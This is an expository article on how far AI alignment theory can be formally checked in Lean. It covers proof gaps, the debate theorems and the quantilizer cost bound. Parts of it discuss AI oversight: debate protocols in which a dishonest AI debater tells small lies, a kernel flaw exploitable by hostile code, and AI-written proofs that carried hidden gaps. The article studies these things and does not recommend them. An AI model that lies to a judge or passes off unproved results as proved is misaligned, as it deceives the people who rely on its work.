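# Which results in AI alignment theory can be checked by a proof assistant

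## What a proof assistant checks and what a result needs first

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of the work is experimental, but a smaller part is mathematical. Researchers describe an idealised agent, a training procedure or a game between programs, then prove something about it or argue that something similar must hold. This theory includes work on debate between AI systems in front of a weaker judge, agents that limit how hard they optimise (quantilizers), the tendency of optimal agents to keep their options open (power-seeking), the problem that Löb's theorem in mathematical logic creates for an agent reasoning about its own proofs, and the statistics of learning. Some of its results are theorems with complete proofs, some are proof sketches, and some are claims in ordinary prose that sound mathematical mainly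 because they appear near a theorem.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Formalization means translating ordinary mathematics, including definitions, theorems and proofs, into such a language. It is a fairly strict test of whether a result in alignment theory is a theorem at all, because a claim without an exact statement can't be translated. People have used Lean most for this work, along with Mathlib, its main shared library of mathematics. Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Mizar are proof assistants with other formal languages.

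### Definitions, proofs and the kernel

Work in Lean starts with definitions of terms such as probability measure, game and policy. Mathlib supplies many of them, and the author writes the rest. The author then states the theorem with every hypothesis spelled out, and writes the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly as a programmer treats "whole number" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. Lean can therefore check a proof mechanically, by checking that the object has the right type.

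Authors seldom write these proof objects by hand. They write tactics, commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify", and Lean builds the proof object from them. The kernel, a small part of the program, then accepts or rejects the finished proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists explicit proofs and a small trusted kernel among the differences between Lean and Isabelle/HOL. Because the kernel checks every proof object, it hardly matters who or what wrote the proof. A tactic may have bugs, and a language model may have produced the text by trial and error, but the kernel should still reject a wrong proof object.

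An axiom in Lean is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean comes with three axioms. One makes two propositions equal if they imply each other, one is the axiom of choice, and one makes related elements equal in a quotient. Users can add more. The *Axioms* chapter of the official Lean Language Reference warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine the proofs that use them. Lean therefore records the axioms that each theorem depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them.

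In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets a mathematician state lemmas, derive the main theorem from them, and prove the lemmas later. It relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, from which Lean can derive anything. A file that contains `sorry` still compiles, with a warning. A theorem with no `sorry` of its own may also depend on a lemma that has one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the editor still shows the double check marks of an accepted proof for such a theorem, and that the gap is visible only in the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

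Such gaps have reached published work. Niels Voss collected earlier cases in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users opened by Rute (2025). In April 2025 a user noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model that writes Lean, proved nothing. This happened because a failed search command in an older version of Lean could close a goal with a `sorry` without warning. Printing the axioms would have revealed the `sorry`.

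### One inequality, on paper and in Lean

Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a random quantity X is large by means of its average E[X]:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

If the households in a street own two cars on average, at most a fifth of them can own ten or more. To prove the general result for a nonnegative quantity X and a threshold a > 0, let I be 1 where X ≥ a and 0 elsewhere. Then a·I ≤ X at every point. Averaging both sides gives a·P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X], and dividing by a gives P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

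Someone who transcribes the displayed formula into Lean and adds nothing gets this, where P is a probability measure on a space Ω and the integral is the expectation:

```
theorem markov (X : Ω → ℝ) (a : ℝ) :
    P.real {ω | a ≤ X ω} ≤ (∫ ω, X ω ∂P) / a := by
  sorry
```

The file compiles. Nobody will ever replace the `sorry`, however, because the statement is false, and it fails in three separate places.

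Suppose a = 0 and X is constantly 1. Division in Lean has to return a value for every pair of real numbers, and it returns 0 for x/0. The left side is 1 and the right side is 1/0 = 0, so the formula becomes 1 ≤ 0.

Now let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and take a = 1. The left side is 1/2 and the mean is 0, so the inequality fails on paper too, regardless of Lean's conventions. Textbooks state it only for nonnegative X.

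The remaining failure, which is easier to miss, occurs when the mean is infinite. Let X equal 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each value adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. On paper the inequality still holds, since any probability is at most infinity. But Mathlib's file *Bochner integral* defines the integral of a real-valued function to be 0 whenever the function is not integrable (roughly, whenever its absolute value has no finite average). With a = 2, the formula again becomes 1 ≤ 0.

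The proof uses each of the repaired statement's three hypotheses in one step. The inequality a·I ≤ X requires X ≥ 0, averaging both sides requires X to be integrable, and dividing by a requires a > 0. Mathlib's *Markov's inequality* opens with the classical form in words, for a nonnegative variable and a positive threshold. That sentence omits integrability because the hypothesis is unnecessary if infinite means are allowed.

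Mathlib proves several versions of Markov's inequality. The one for real-valued functions assumes nonnegativity and integrability and has the product form a·P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]. This holds for every real a, so the sign of a matters only when dividing by it. Another version, for measurable functions with values in [0, ∞], needs no integrability because the integral can be infinite, though its divided form excludes the thresholds 0 and ∞. Both are reasonable formalizations of the same theorem on paper, and the choice of number system determines which hypotheses the author has to state.

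The default values involve no contradiction, though they look perverse to a newcomer. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, defends the rule 1/0 = 0 as mathematically valid and points out that many theorem provers use it. Default values also save work. In a 2023 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Kevin Buzzard gave the example of (a+b)/c = a/c + b/c, which then holds even for c = 0, and Sebastien Gouezel gave the change-of-variables formula for integrals, where both sides are 0 if the function is not integrable. However, a familiar formula may have an unfamiliar meaning in edge cases such as division by zero.

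A false statement is the better outcome, because attempts to prove it fail and someone looks for the reason. The same convention can also make a statement too easy to prove. In Lean, the variable above with the infinite mean satisfies E[X] ≤ 5, because its integral is defined as 0. A theorem that assumes "the expected cost is at most 5", without also assuming that the cost is integrable, therefore applies to costs that are infinite on average. A theorem that concludes "the expected cost is at most 5" may establish nothing of interest about such costs. The kernel will accept a correct proof of either theorem.

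### What the kernel leaves to a reader

The proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. A reader has to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper. A faithful statement has the same content as the paper's theorem, no weaker and with no added assumptions.

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, distinguishes four properties of a translation. Type-correctness means that the kernel accepts the text. Completeness means that no placeholder remains. Semantic correctness means that the formal theorem states exactly the original one under the same definitions. Proof faithfulness means that the formal proof follows the strategy of the original proof. Lean checks type-correctness and completeness by itself. The other two properties need a judge, because they depend on whether a formal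 text matches an English one, and no algorithm can decide that in general.

There is a partial substitute when a trusted formal version of the statement already exists. During training, AIProver's verifier tries to prove in Lean that the new statement implies the trusted one and that the trusted one implies the new. If it can prove only one implication, the new statement is treated as too weak or too strong and gets half marks. Someone still had to judge the trusted version, however. Jana and colleagues found no reliable check for proof faithfulness and did not score it. This matters little to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but more to those who want to know whether the original argument was sound, because automated translators often repair a flawed step without reporting it.

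How far one should trust the mechanical check depends on who wrote the proof. The manual's chapter on validation describes increasingly strict checks, from the marks in the editor through `#print axioms` to a tool called comparator. To use comparator, a trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate "challenge" file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves that statement. The manual treats unreviewed proofs by AI systems as possibly malicious, but it reserves comparator for high-risk settings such as prize competitions. Users of comparator must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, the tool, the sandbox, and whoever wrote the challenge.

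Kernels do have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a fix of 22 July 2026 for a flaw that could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found the flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To exploit it, an attacker had to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible, and the flaw did not affect comparator. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a flaw and much more likely to misstate the theorem. In the discussion that Rute began, Timothy Chow remarked that even when the author cooperates, an ordinary referee finds it very hard to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the preprint. He proposed setting that problem aside for now and working on famous conjectures, whose statements many people have examined, but alignment theory has few such statements.

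*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) addresses the referee's problem with a tool called LeanTrail, which goes through a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems one at a time. For each item, an ordinary search ranks the declarations in the Lean code and keeps the top twenty. The correct declaration ranked first in fewer than half of the cases but was always in the top twenty. A language model then labels each candidate as equivalent to the paper's item, a partial match, or no match. Separately, a program follows each declaration's dependencies and looks for `sorryAx`. The model isn't given the result of that check, so it can misjudge a statement but cannot turn an unproved result into a proved one.

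The two answers together put each item in one of five states. Two annotators had already classified 98 items from three Lean projects by hand: 7 were formalized, with a faithful statement and a complete proof; 5 had a faithful statement but no complete proof; 23 were partial matches, which differed materially from the paper; 13 existed only in the project's written plan; and 50 were missing. Only 7 of the 35 items with some counterpart in the Lean code were therefore formalized. These counts describe the three projects, not Lean projects in general.

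In one of the partial matches, the paper gives a bound, with a constant c > 0, for sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members. The paper uses the same c for all sets. The Lean statement reverses the order of the quantifiers, so each set can have its own c. This is a much weaker claim, although the two versions differ only in the position of a few symbols. A lemma in the same project has a faithful Lean statement, but its proof depends on a `sorry` elsewhere.

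LeanTrail chose the right state for 91.8% of the items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as its judge and for 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. The direction of the errors matters more than the small difference in scores. When Gemini reported an item as formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never overstated an item, but it recognised only 52.4% of the formalized ones and marked the others down for differences that the annotators thought immaterial. Only seven items were formalized, so the 17.9% and 52.4% figures are based on very few cases. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm any report of "formalized" before relying on it.

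A theorem's statement can also include an assumption that no list of axioms will show. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* deals with both kinds of assumption. The paper studies the Stag Hunt, a game in which everybody does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator loses out. It proves that when players can attest their intentions through a given mechanism, attesting "cooperate" is weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than the alternative. Tests record the output of `#print axioms` for all 56 declarations, so the build fails if a `sorry` or a new axiom is added later. The theorem also assumes that the attestations are truthful. This assumption is a condition on an object in the theorem, and `#print axioms` does not list conditions. The formalization states it in one named place, with one example that satisfies it and another that violates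 it.

It is useful to have one example that satisfies the theorem's condition and one that doesn't. Together they show that the theorem isn't vacuously true and that the word "truthful" rules something out. The doubtful part of an alignment result is usually an assumption about an agent or a judge, so giving these examples is more useful than counting axioms.

### Automated provers in late 2026

Automated systems can now prove many theorems if someone gives them the statement. The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* of lean-eval, a public benchmark, collects hard theorems that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of additions. Most already have proofs on paper. People review each statement before it is added, and the program comparator checks each solution. The organisers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch. By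 late 2026 the leading entry, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 of them. Its solutions include Milnor's exotic sphere in seven dimensions, Mostow's rigidity theorem and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl had proved on paper.

Results differ when the system has to write the statement as well as the proof. Jana and colleagues gave 39 systems 771 theorems with their proofs in English and allowed each system four attempts per theorem. Their October 2026 results for two general coding agents, with and without AIProver as an assistant, were as follows.

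| System | Lean accepts the file | Faithful statement and complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100.0% | 79.8% |

Two language models judged whether the statements were faithful, so the right-hand column contains some error, and it comes from a team with a system to promote. The gap between the columns is too wide for these problems to explain. Other tests also show a gap. On ShadowBench, another set of research-level statements, the best agent produced Lean that compiled for 61.8% of them and matched the meaning for 11.2%. Even the large successes relied on people for the statements. Mathematicians supplied the target statements for Claude's formalization of Fermat's last theorem, which took eleven days and six billion tokens of output.

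Proofs are also becoming cheap. The strongest combination in the table cost $1.55 per attempt. When proofs are this cheap, the hardest part of a formalization is deciding exactly what to prove. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, describes two ways a hypothetical proving tool might go wrong. It might return a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician meant, and it might mishandle boundary cases such as zero denominators. A vague claim makes the first failure likely, because the easiest reading to prove may well be the least interesting. An author who has fixed the definitions, the order of the quantifiers and the edge cases leaves a prover much less room for either error.

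### Four questions and four verdicts

The status of a result in alignment theory depends on what its authors have proved on paper, what a proof assistant has accepted, what required mathematics the libraries still lack, and what people claim based on the theorem beyond what it proves.

For Markov's inequality, the answers are easy. The paper proof takes three lines, Mathlib has several versions of the result, and the libraries lack nothing the proof needs. The question about further claims still matters, because an engineer who substitutes the average flood level of the past thirty years for E[X] takes a step that no version of the inequality covers and Lean cannot check. Much of the interest of alignment results lies in similar steps, from a property of a model to a property of some future machine.

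The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Checked | A proof assistant has accepted a public proof of the result, or of a stated version of it. |
| Ready to check | The authors have written out every definition and hypothesis, and the libraries hold the necessary mathematics. |
| Waiting on the library | The result is precise on paper but rests on mathematics that no library yet holds in usable form. |
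| Not a theorem | The claim has no formal statement, whatever theorems stand near it. |

Each verdict applies to a statement, so a single paper can receive several. For instance, a theorem about debate has a proof in Lean, but the hope that debate will keep a powerful system honest has no formal statement. "A stated version" may mean a special case or a finite version, which may be much easier to prove than the result the paper is known for. "Ready to check" means that only labour remains, some of which a machine can now do. "Waiting on the library" is the verdict most likely to go out of date, because a missing definition can be added to Mathlib at any time.

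## A debate theorem checked in Lean

In an AI safety debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems whose work people can't check directly. If each debater can point to the weakest step in the other's argument, the debate should narrow to a question the judge can settle. For example, a judge without time to review a long contract may still be able to settle a dispute about one clause.

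The 2018 paper also has a theorem that, with optimal play on both sides, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. An amount is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it repeats itself, so the judge can't feasibly rerun the computation.

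### How debate reaches PSPACE

The usual argument repeatedly halves the computation. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after T steps, and Bob denies it. Alice writes out the full contents of memory at the halfway point. If her final answer is wrong, she has made a false claim about either the first half or the second, and Bob names the half he disputes. They do the same with that half. After about log₂ T rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, this takes 100 rounds, and the judge reads about 100 snapshots of memory.

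Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins by exploring every line of play, one at a time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to 1981 work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer.

Honest Bob may have to run 2⁹⁹ steps himself to know which half is wrong, so the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question.

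### The doubly-efficient theorem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped both assumptions. Its debates are "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more time than the task takes, and the judge needs far less. A dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

An oracle stands for human judgement. It is a black box that takes a question, written as l bits, and returns yes or no. For each question it says yes with some fixed probability, independently each time. The task is a program M that runs for T steps and may consult the oracle along the way. The correct answer is "yes" if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3. The theorem makes two promises about a debate in which Alice argues for yes:

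- Completeness: if the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the correct answer is no, Alice wins against an honest Bob with probability at most 2/5, whatever she does.

The margin looks thin, but about 130 repetitions with a majority vote raise 3/5 to 99%.

There is a condition on M. A small error in each of T answers can add up to a large error at the end, so M must not be too sensitive to the oracle. It is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

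|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

If each answer's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability that M outputs yes shifts by less than about Kε. K is about 1 for a program that asks one randomly chosen question, and can be about T for a program that asks T questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes.

Under this condition, an honest debater needs time O(K²T log T), where O(·) hides a constant factor. The judge needs time O(K² + l log T) and asks the oracle O(K²) questions. The number of questions doesn't depend on T, so for a fixed K the judge asks no more questions about a trillion-step computation than about a short one. K is at most of order T for every T-step program, but the theorem saves the judge work only when K grows more slowly than √T.

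### One round with numbers

The debate builds a transcript of a run of M, one bit per step. In each round Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and Bob accepts or objects. If he accepts, the players flip a coin that comes up 1 with probability p and add the result to the transcript. If he objects, the judge, whom the Lean code calls Vera, samples the oracle and compares the result with p, and her ruling ends the debate. If Bob never objects, the last bit of the transcript decides the outcome.

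In the paper, the debaters generate the coin flip themselves. Each names a number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers, drop the whole-number part, and record a 1 if the remainder is at most p. As long as one of them chooses uniformly at random, the remainder is also uniform, so neither can bias the flip alone. This works only if neither sees the other's number in advance. The protocol therefore asks for each number from a separate copy of the debater that can't communicate with the original, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination.

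One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Suppose that a step asks whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, that 75% of raters would say it does, and that K = 1. The protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉ = 150 and measures every tolerance in fractions of 1/d.

An honest Alice estimates the probability by sampling and states 0.7504. Bob estimates 0.7497. He objects only if the two numbers differ by 1/(2d) ≈ 0.0033 or more, so he accepts. To flip the coin, Alice names 0.62 and Bob names 0.81, which add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.7504, so the next bit is 1 and the study counts as flawed.

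Now suppose that Alice wants to keep the study in the review and states 0.70. Bob objects. Vera draws

192 · d² · ln 100 = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

samples from the oracle and finds, say, 0.7502. She rules against Alice whenever the gap is at least 1/(4d) ≈ 0.0017, and here it is 0.05. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on sampling error, puts the chance that Vera's estimate is off by 1/(8d) or more below 1 in 50.

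Nobody will collect 19.9 million opinions about one study, and doubling K quadruples the number needed. The debaters take even more samples at every step. But in training, their samples would come from what a model has already learned about human judgement, and only Vera's would require human time. The constants seem suited more to the proof than to practical use.

Alice can still tell small lies, because honest Bob will usually let an error of 0.002 pass. The proof uses the Lipschitz condition to bound their effect. A debate in which every stated probability is within 1/d of the truth amounts to an honest run of M with a slightly different oracle, so M's chance of outputting yes changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. Accounting for sampling error then gives the two constants. An honest Alice wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634, which is above 3/5. A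 dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which is exactly 2/5.

### The Lean proof

Irving (2023) announced a Lean 4 proof of this theorem in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* on 27 November 2023, the same date as the paper. He called the theorem fairly simple and the work a useful way to learn Lean 4.

The proof needs probability distributions. Mathlib's type for them, `PMF` (probability mass function), allows infinitely many possible outcomes, so lemmas about real-valued averages need integrability conditions, as Markov's inequality did. Irving found these conditions annoying enough to write his own type, `Prob`, in which only finitely many outcomes have positive probability, so every average is a finite sum. A `Prob` consists of the probabilities, a proof that none is negative, and a proof that they add up to 1. Irving wasn't sure this was the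 right design, since sums in [0, ∞] would also have avoided the problem.

`Prob` can only represent distributions with finitely many possible values. That is enough for the oracle, which has only two answers, but not for the paper's coin, which uses a uniform random number between 0 and 1. A coin with probability p does fit into `Prob`, and the Lean protocol includes that coin in its rules.

A type called `Comp` describes computations that can query oracles. Such a computation either returns a result, draws a random value and continues, or sends a string of bits to a named oracle and continues in one of two ways depending on the answer. The definition doesn't specify how the oracle answers, so a computation can get an answer only by making a query, and Lean can count the queries. There is conceptually only one oracle, but Irving gave it several names to count the queries by Alice, Bob and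 Vera separately.

The announcement gave completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5. Replying to Kevin Buzzard in a parallel thread, Irving explained that these are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. The soundness figure in the paper is 2/5 because it bounds the probability that an honest Bob loses. This means he wins with probability at least 3/5, so the two versions agree.

### Where the formal theorem differs from the paper

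The README of the Lean repository, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists the differences in the complexity bounds and the Lipschitz condition. In the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the coin and the constants.

| Point | Paper | Lean | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Every step of the computation | Oracle questions only | Weaker |
| Memory | A bound in a separate theorem on deterministic debate | No bound | Weaker as an account of efficiency, but no loss for this theorem |
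| Coin | The debaters produce it together | The rules supply it | Weaker |
| Lipschitz condition | Must hold for all inputs | Must hold for the input under debate | Stronger |
| Constants | As in the worked example | Different values | None on the form of the result |

Counting only oracle questions leaves out much of what "efficient" means, because a player in the Lean version could solve an arbitrarily hard problem between two questions and still count as efficient. The formal result shows that the honest players win and bounds how often each player consults the oracle. Lean hasn't checked that their other work is also light, though this is fairly clear from the protocol, since they mostly average answers and compare numbers.

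The Lean version's Lipschitz condition is weaker than the paper's, so its theorem covers more cases. If a program is steady on most inputs but fragile on one, the Lean theorem still covers every input on which it is steady, while the paper's theorem doesn't apply to the program at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the formalized ones.

The Lean version may also avoid a gap in the printed proof. In the paper, an oracle assigns each question one probability, and the proof accounts for Alice's small lies by adjusting those probabilities, which seems to work only if no question is asked twice. Consider a program that asks the same question 20 million times, with opinion evenly split. It outputs yes if the first 10 million answers contain at least 10,000 more yeses than the last 10 million. This almost never happens if every answer has the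 same probability of being yes, so K = 1 is more than enough. But Alice can state a probability of 0.502 in every round of the first half and 0.498 in every round of the second. Each lie is too small for honest Bob to object to, and together they give the first half a lead of about 40,000 yeses. The program then almost always outputs a false yes, so the protocol as printed is not sound.

In Irving's code, each player receives the whole transcript, which grows by one bit per round. If the honest players pass all of it to the oracle, the oracle can never receive the same question twice. The program in the example then has a large K, because an alternative oracle may treat early and late questions differently, and the protocol tightens its tolerances to account for the larger K. On paper, the simplest repair would be to let the alternative oracle O′ in the Lipschitz condition depend on the whole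 transcript.

### Debate theorems without a formal proof

The Lean repository covers only the stochastic theorem, and its README mentions the PSPACE result as background. *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean* (Ceresa and Sánchez, 2025) studies the games that some blockchains use to settle disputes about a computation, which are closely related to the halving game. One player reveals parts of the computation and the other chooses which path to follow, until what remains is easy to check. The paper gives machine-checked winning strategies for an honest player on either side, so the halving argument itself is ready to check. The full statement about PSPACE also needs a usable formal theory of memory-bounded machines, which the debate repository doesn't supply, so its verdict should probably be "waiting on the library".

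The later paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of recursive debate. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is composite, so they know that she is wrong about some range. But Bob would have to factor the number to say which one, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. In the paper's protocol, Bob instead assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and Alice earns a reward only if she can tell in which direction a probability is wrong. An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion.

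The main theorem of the first preprint was wrong. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given others), and the July 2026 revision corrects this by using marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is overall). Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error. An attempt to prove the original theorem in Lean would probably have stalled there too. No formal proof of the corrected theorem seems to be public.

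The same three researchers then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice counts 66 in favour. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob finds an error with probability above 1/4 by picking one of them at random. If Alice counts only 50 in favour, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob can reject the argument for that reason alone.

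Bob's best sampling plan guarantees him a 1/ρ chance of success in each round, where ρ is the fractional block sensitivity. Over d rounds he exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64, so about 300 debates catch a false claim 99% of the time, while a full search would cover 99³, or 970,299, claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Their proof that Bob catches a false claim takes about a page and uses only finite sums and induction on the number of rounds. It is ready to check in Lean and would be a good next project for anyone extending the existing work.

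Debate relies on two systems of similar ability, one of them honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask what a judge can do with a single untrusted system. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE. But its proof requires access to the inner workings of the computation, and the theorem fails once the computation consults a black box, or oracle, such as human judgement. The debate theorem still holds in that setting. Chen and colleagues construct single-prover protocols for two cases, where the result tolerates a small share of wrong oracle answers, or where the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. In the second case the judge asks only one question, but the security proof assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. These results are stated precisely, but checking them in Lean probably has to wait for more library support.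 Two Lean projects may eventually provide it. VCVio's *Machine-Checked Cryptographic Proofs in Lean* has a type for oracle computations much like Irving's, and ArkLib's *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean* defines general protocols between a prover and a verifier.

The sumcheck protocol, an important piece of single-prover theory, lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial over exponentially many points. The verifier replaces the variables with random numbers one at a time. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) proved the protocol's soundness and completeness in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They derived both properties from a set of axioms and then showed that polynomials in several variables satisfy those axioms. Sumcheck is central to the standard proof of IP = PSPACE, so it belongs to the part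 of the theory that does not carry over to black-box judges.

### Verdict

Lean has checked a version of the doubly-efficient stochastic debate theorem that counts oracle queries instead of running time and assumes a fair coin mechanism. Anyone building on the proof will probably have to update it first, because Reservoir's *debate* page lists a dependency on Mathlib v4.8.0, which is many releases behind 2026 versions of Lean.

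The theorem idealises the human judge. It treats people's answers to a question as independent draws with a fixed probability, so the average over millions of answers is stable, whereas real raters get tired, influence one another and react to wording. It also assumes that both debaters can sample from the same distribution of answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate how much AI systems know about human judgement. The biggest assumption is that the oracle defines the correct answer. If most people are wrong about a type of question, the "honest" debater is the one who predicts their mistake, and under the theorem that debater has the advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

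## The quantilizer cost bound

Quantilization is a proposal for limiting the harm an AI system can do when its goal leaves out something its designers care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. An expected utility maximizer with that goal always takes the action with the highest score, even if that action crashes the market.

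Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed a more cautious rule in a 2016 workshop paper. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution allows.

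Taylor's main theorem applies to every nonnegative cost function. It bounds the quantilizer's expected cost by 1/q times the expected cost of following the base distribution. Nobody has to know the cost function, which makes the theorem attractive for goals that people can't fully write down.

### Proof of the bound

Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) restates Taylor's theorems and proves them for finitely many actions. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Sort the actions from best to worst, with ties in any fixed order, and add up their base probabilities from the top. Call the action that first brings the total to q or more the cut action, and let m be the total for the actions above it, so that m < q ≤ m + D(cut). The quantilizer's probabilities are:

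- D(a)/q for each action above the cut
- 1 − m/q for the cut action
- 0 for each action below the cut

The probabilities Q(a) add up to 1. The first step is to show that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. The two sides are equal for actions above the cut, and the left side is 0 for actions below it. For the cut action, dividing q ≤ m + D(cut) by q and rearranging gives Q(cut) = 1 − m/q ≤ D(cut)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of action a. Multiplying the inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

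E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

If the cost is 1 for an action that causes a disaster and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. When that probability is one in 100,000 under the base distribution, it is at most one in 1,000 under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. It reaches that limit if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. A maximizer choosing among the same actions might be certain to cause a disaster.

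The proof multiplies by c(a), so it requires c(a) ≥ 0. Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to two actions, one with cost 100 and the other with cost −100. Its expected cost is 0. If the action with cost 100 has the higher utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and has an expected cost of 100. Carey extends the bound to costs that can be as low as −b, for a fixed b. Adding b to every cost makes them all nonnegative, and subtracting b at the end gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q + b(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01, the extra term is 99b.

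### Why no other rule does better

Taylor's companion theorem concerns a designer who knows only that the cost is nonnegative and averages at most some k > 0 under the base distribution D. For any strategy S, let a* be the action with the largest S(a)/D(a). The cost might be k/D(a*) for that action and 0 for all others, which averages exactly k under D and k·S(a*)/D(a*) under S. A strategy that guarantees an expected cost of at most k/q must therefore satisfy S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility under that cap by giving the best action all the probability the cap allows, then the next best, until the total reaches 1.

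If S gives any probability to an action that the base distribution never takes, that action could have unlimited cost, so S has no guarantee on its cost. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this rules out many schemes that mix imitation with optimization. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and typicality still chooses one fixed action, and when there is a continuum of actions, that action may have base probability 0.

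The theorem also requires that costs can be arbitrarily large, which isn't true in the disaster example. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, four actions are equally likely, and the average cost under the base distribution is at most 0.5. With q = 0.625, the quantilizer takes the best three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the worst case, its two most likely actions both cost 1, so the expected cost is 0.8. Taking the same three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the same worst-case expected cost and a higher expected utility. The cost bound still holds when costs are capped, but the quantilizer is no longer always the best choice.

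### What a formal statement must settle

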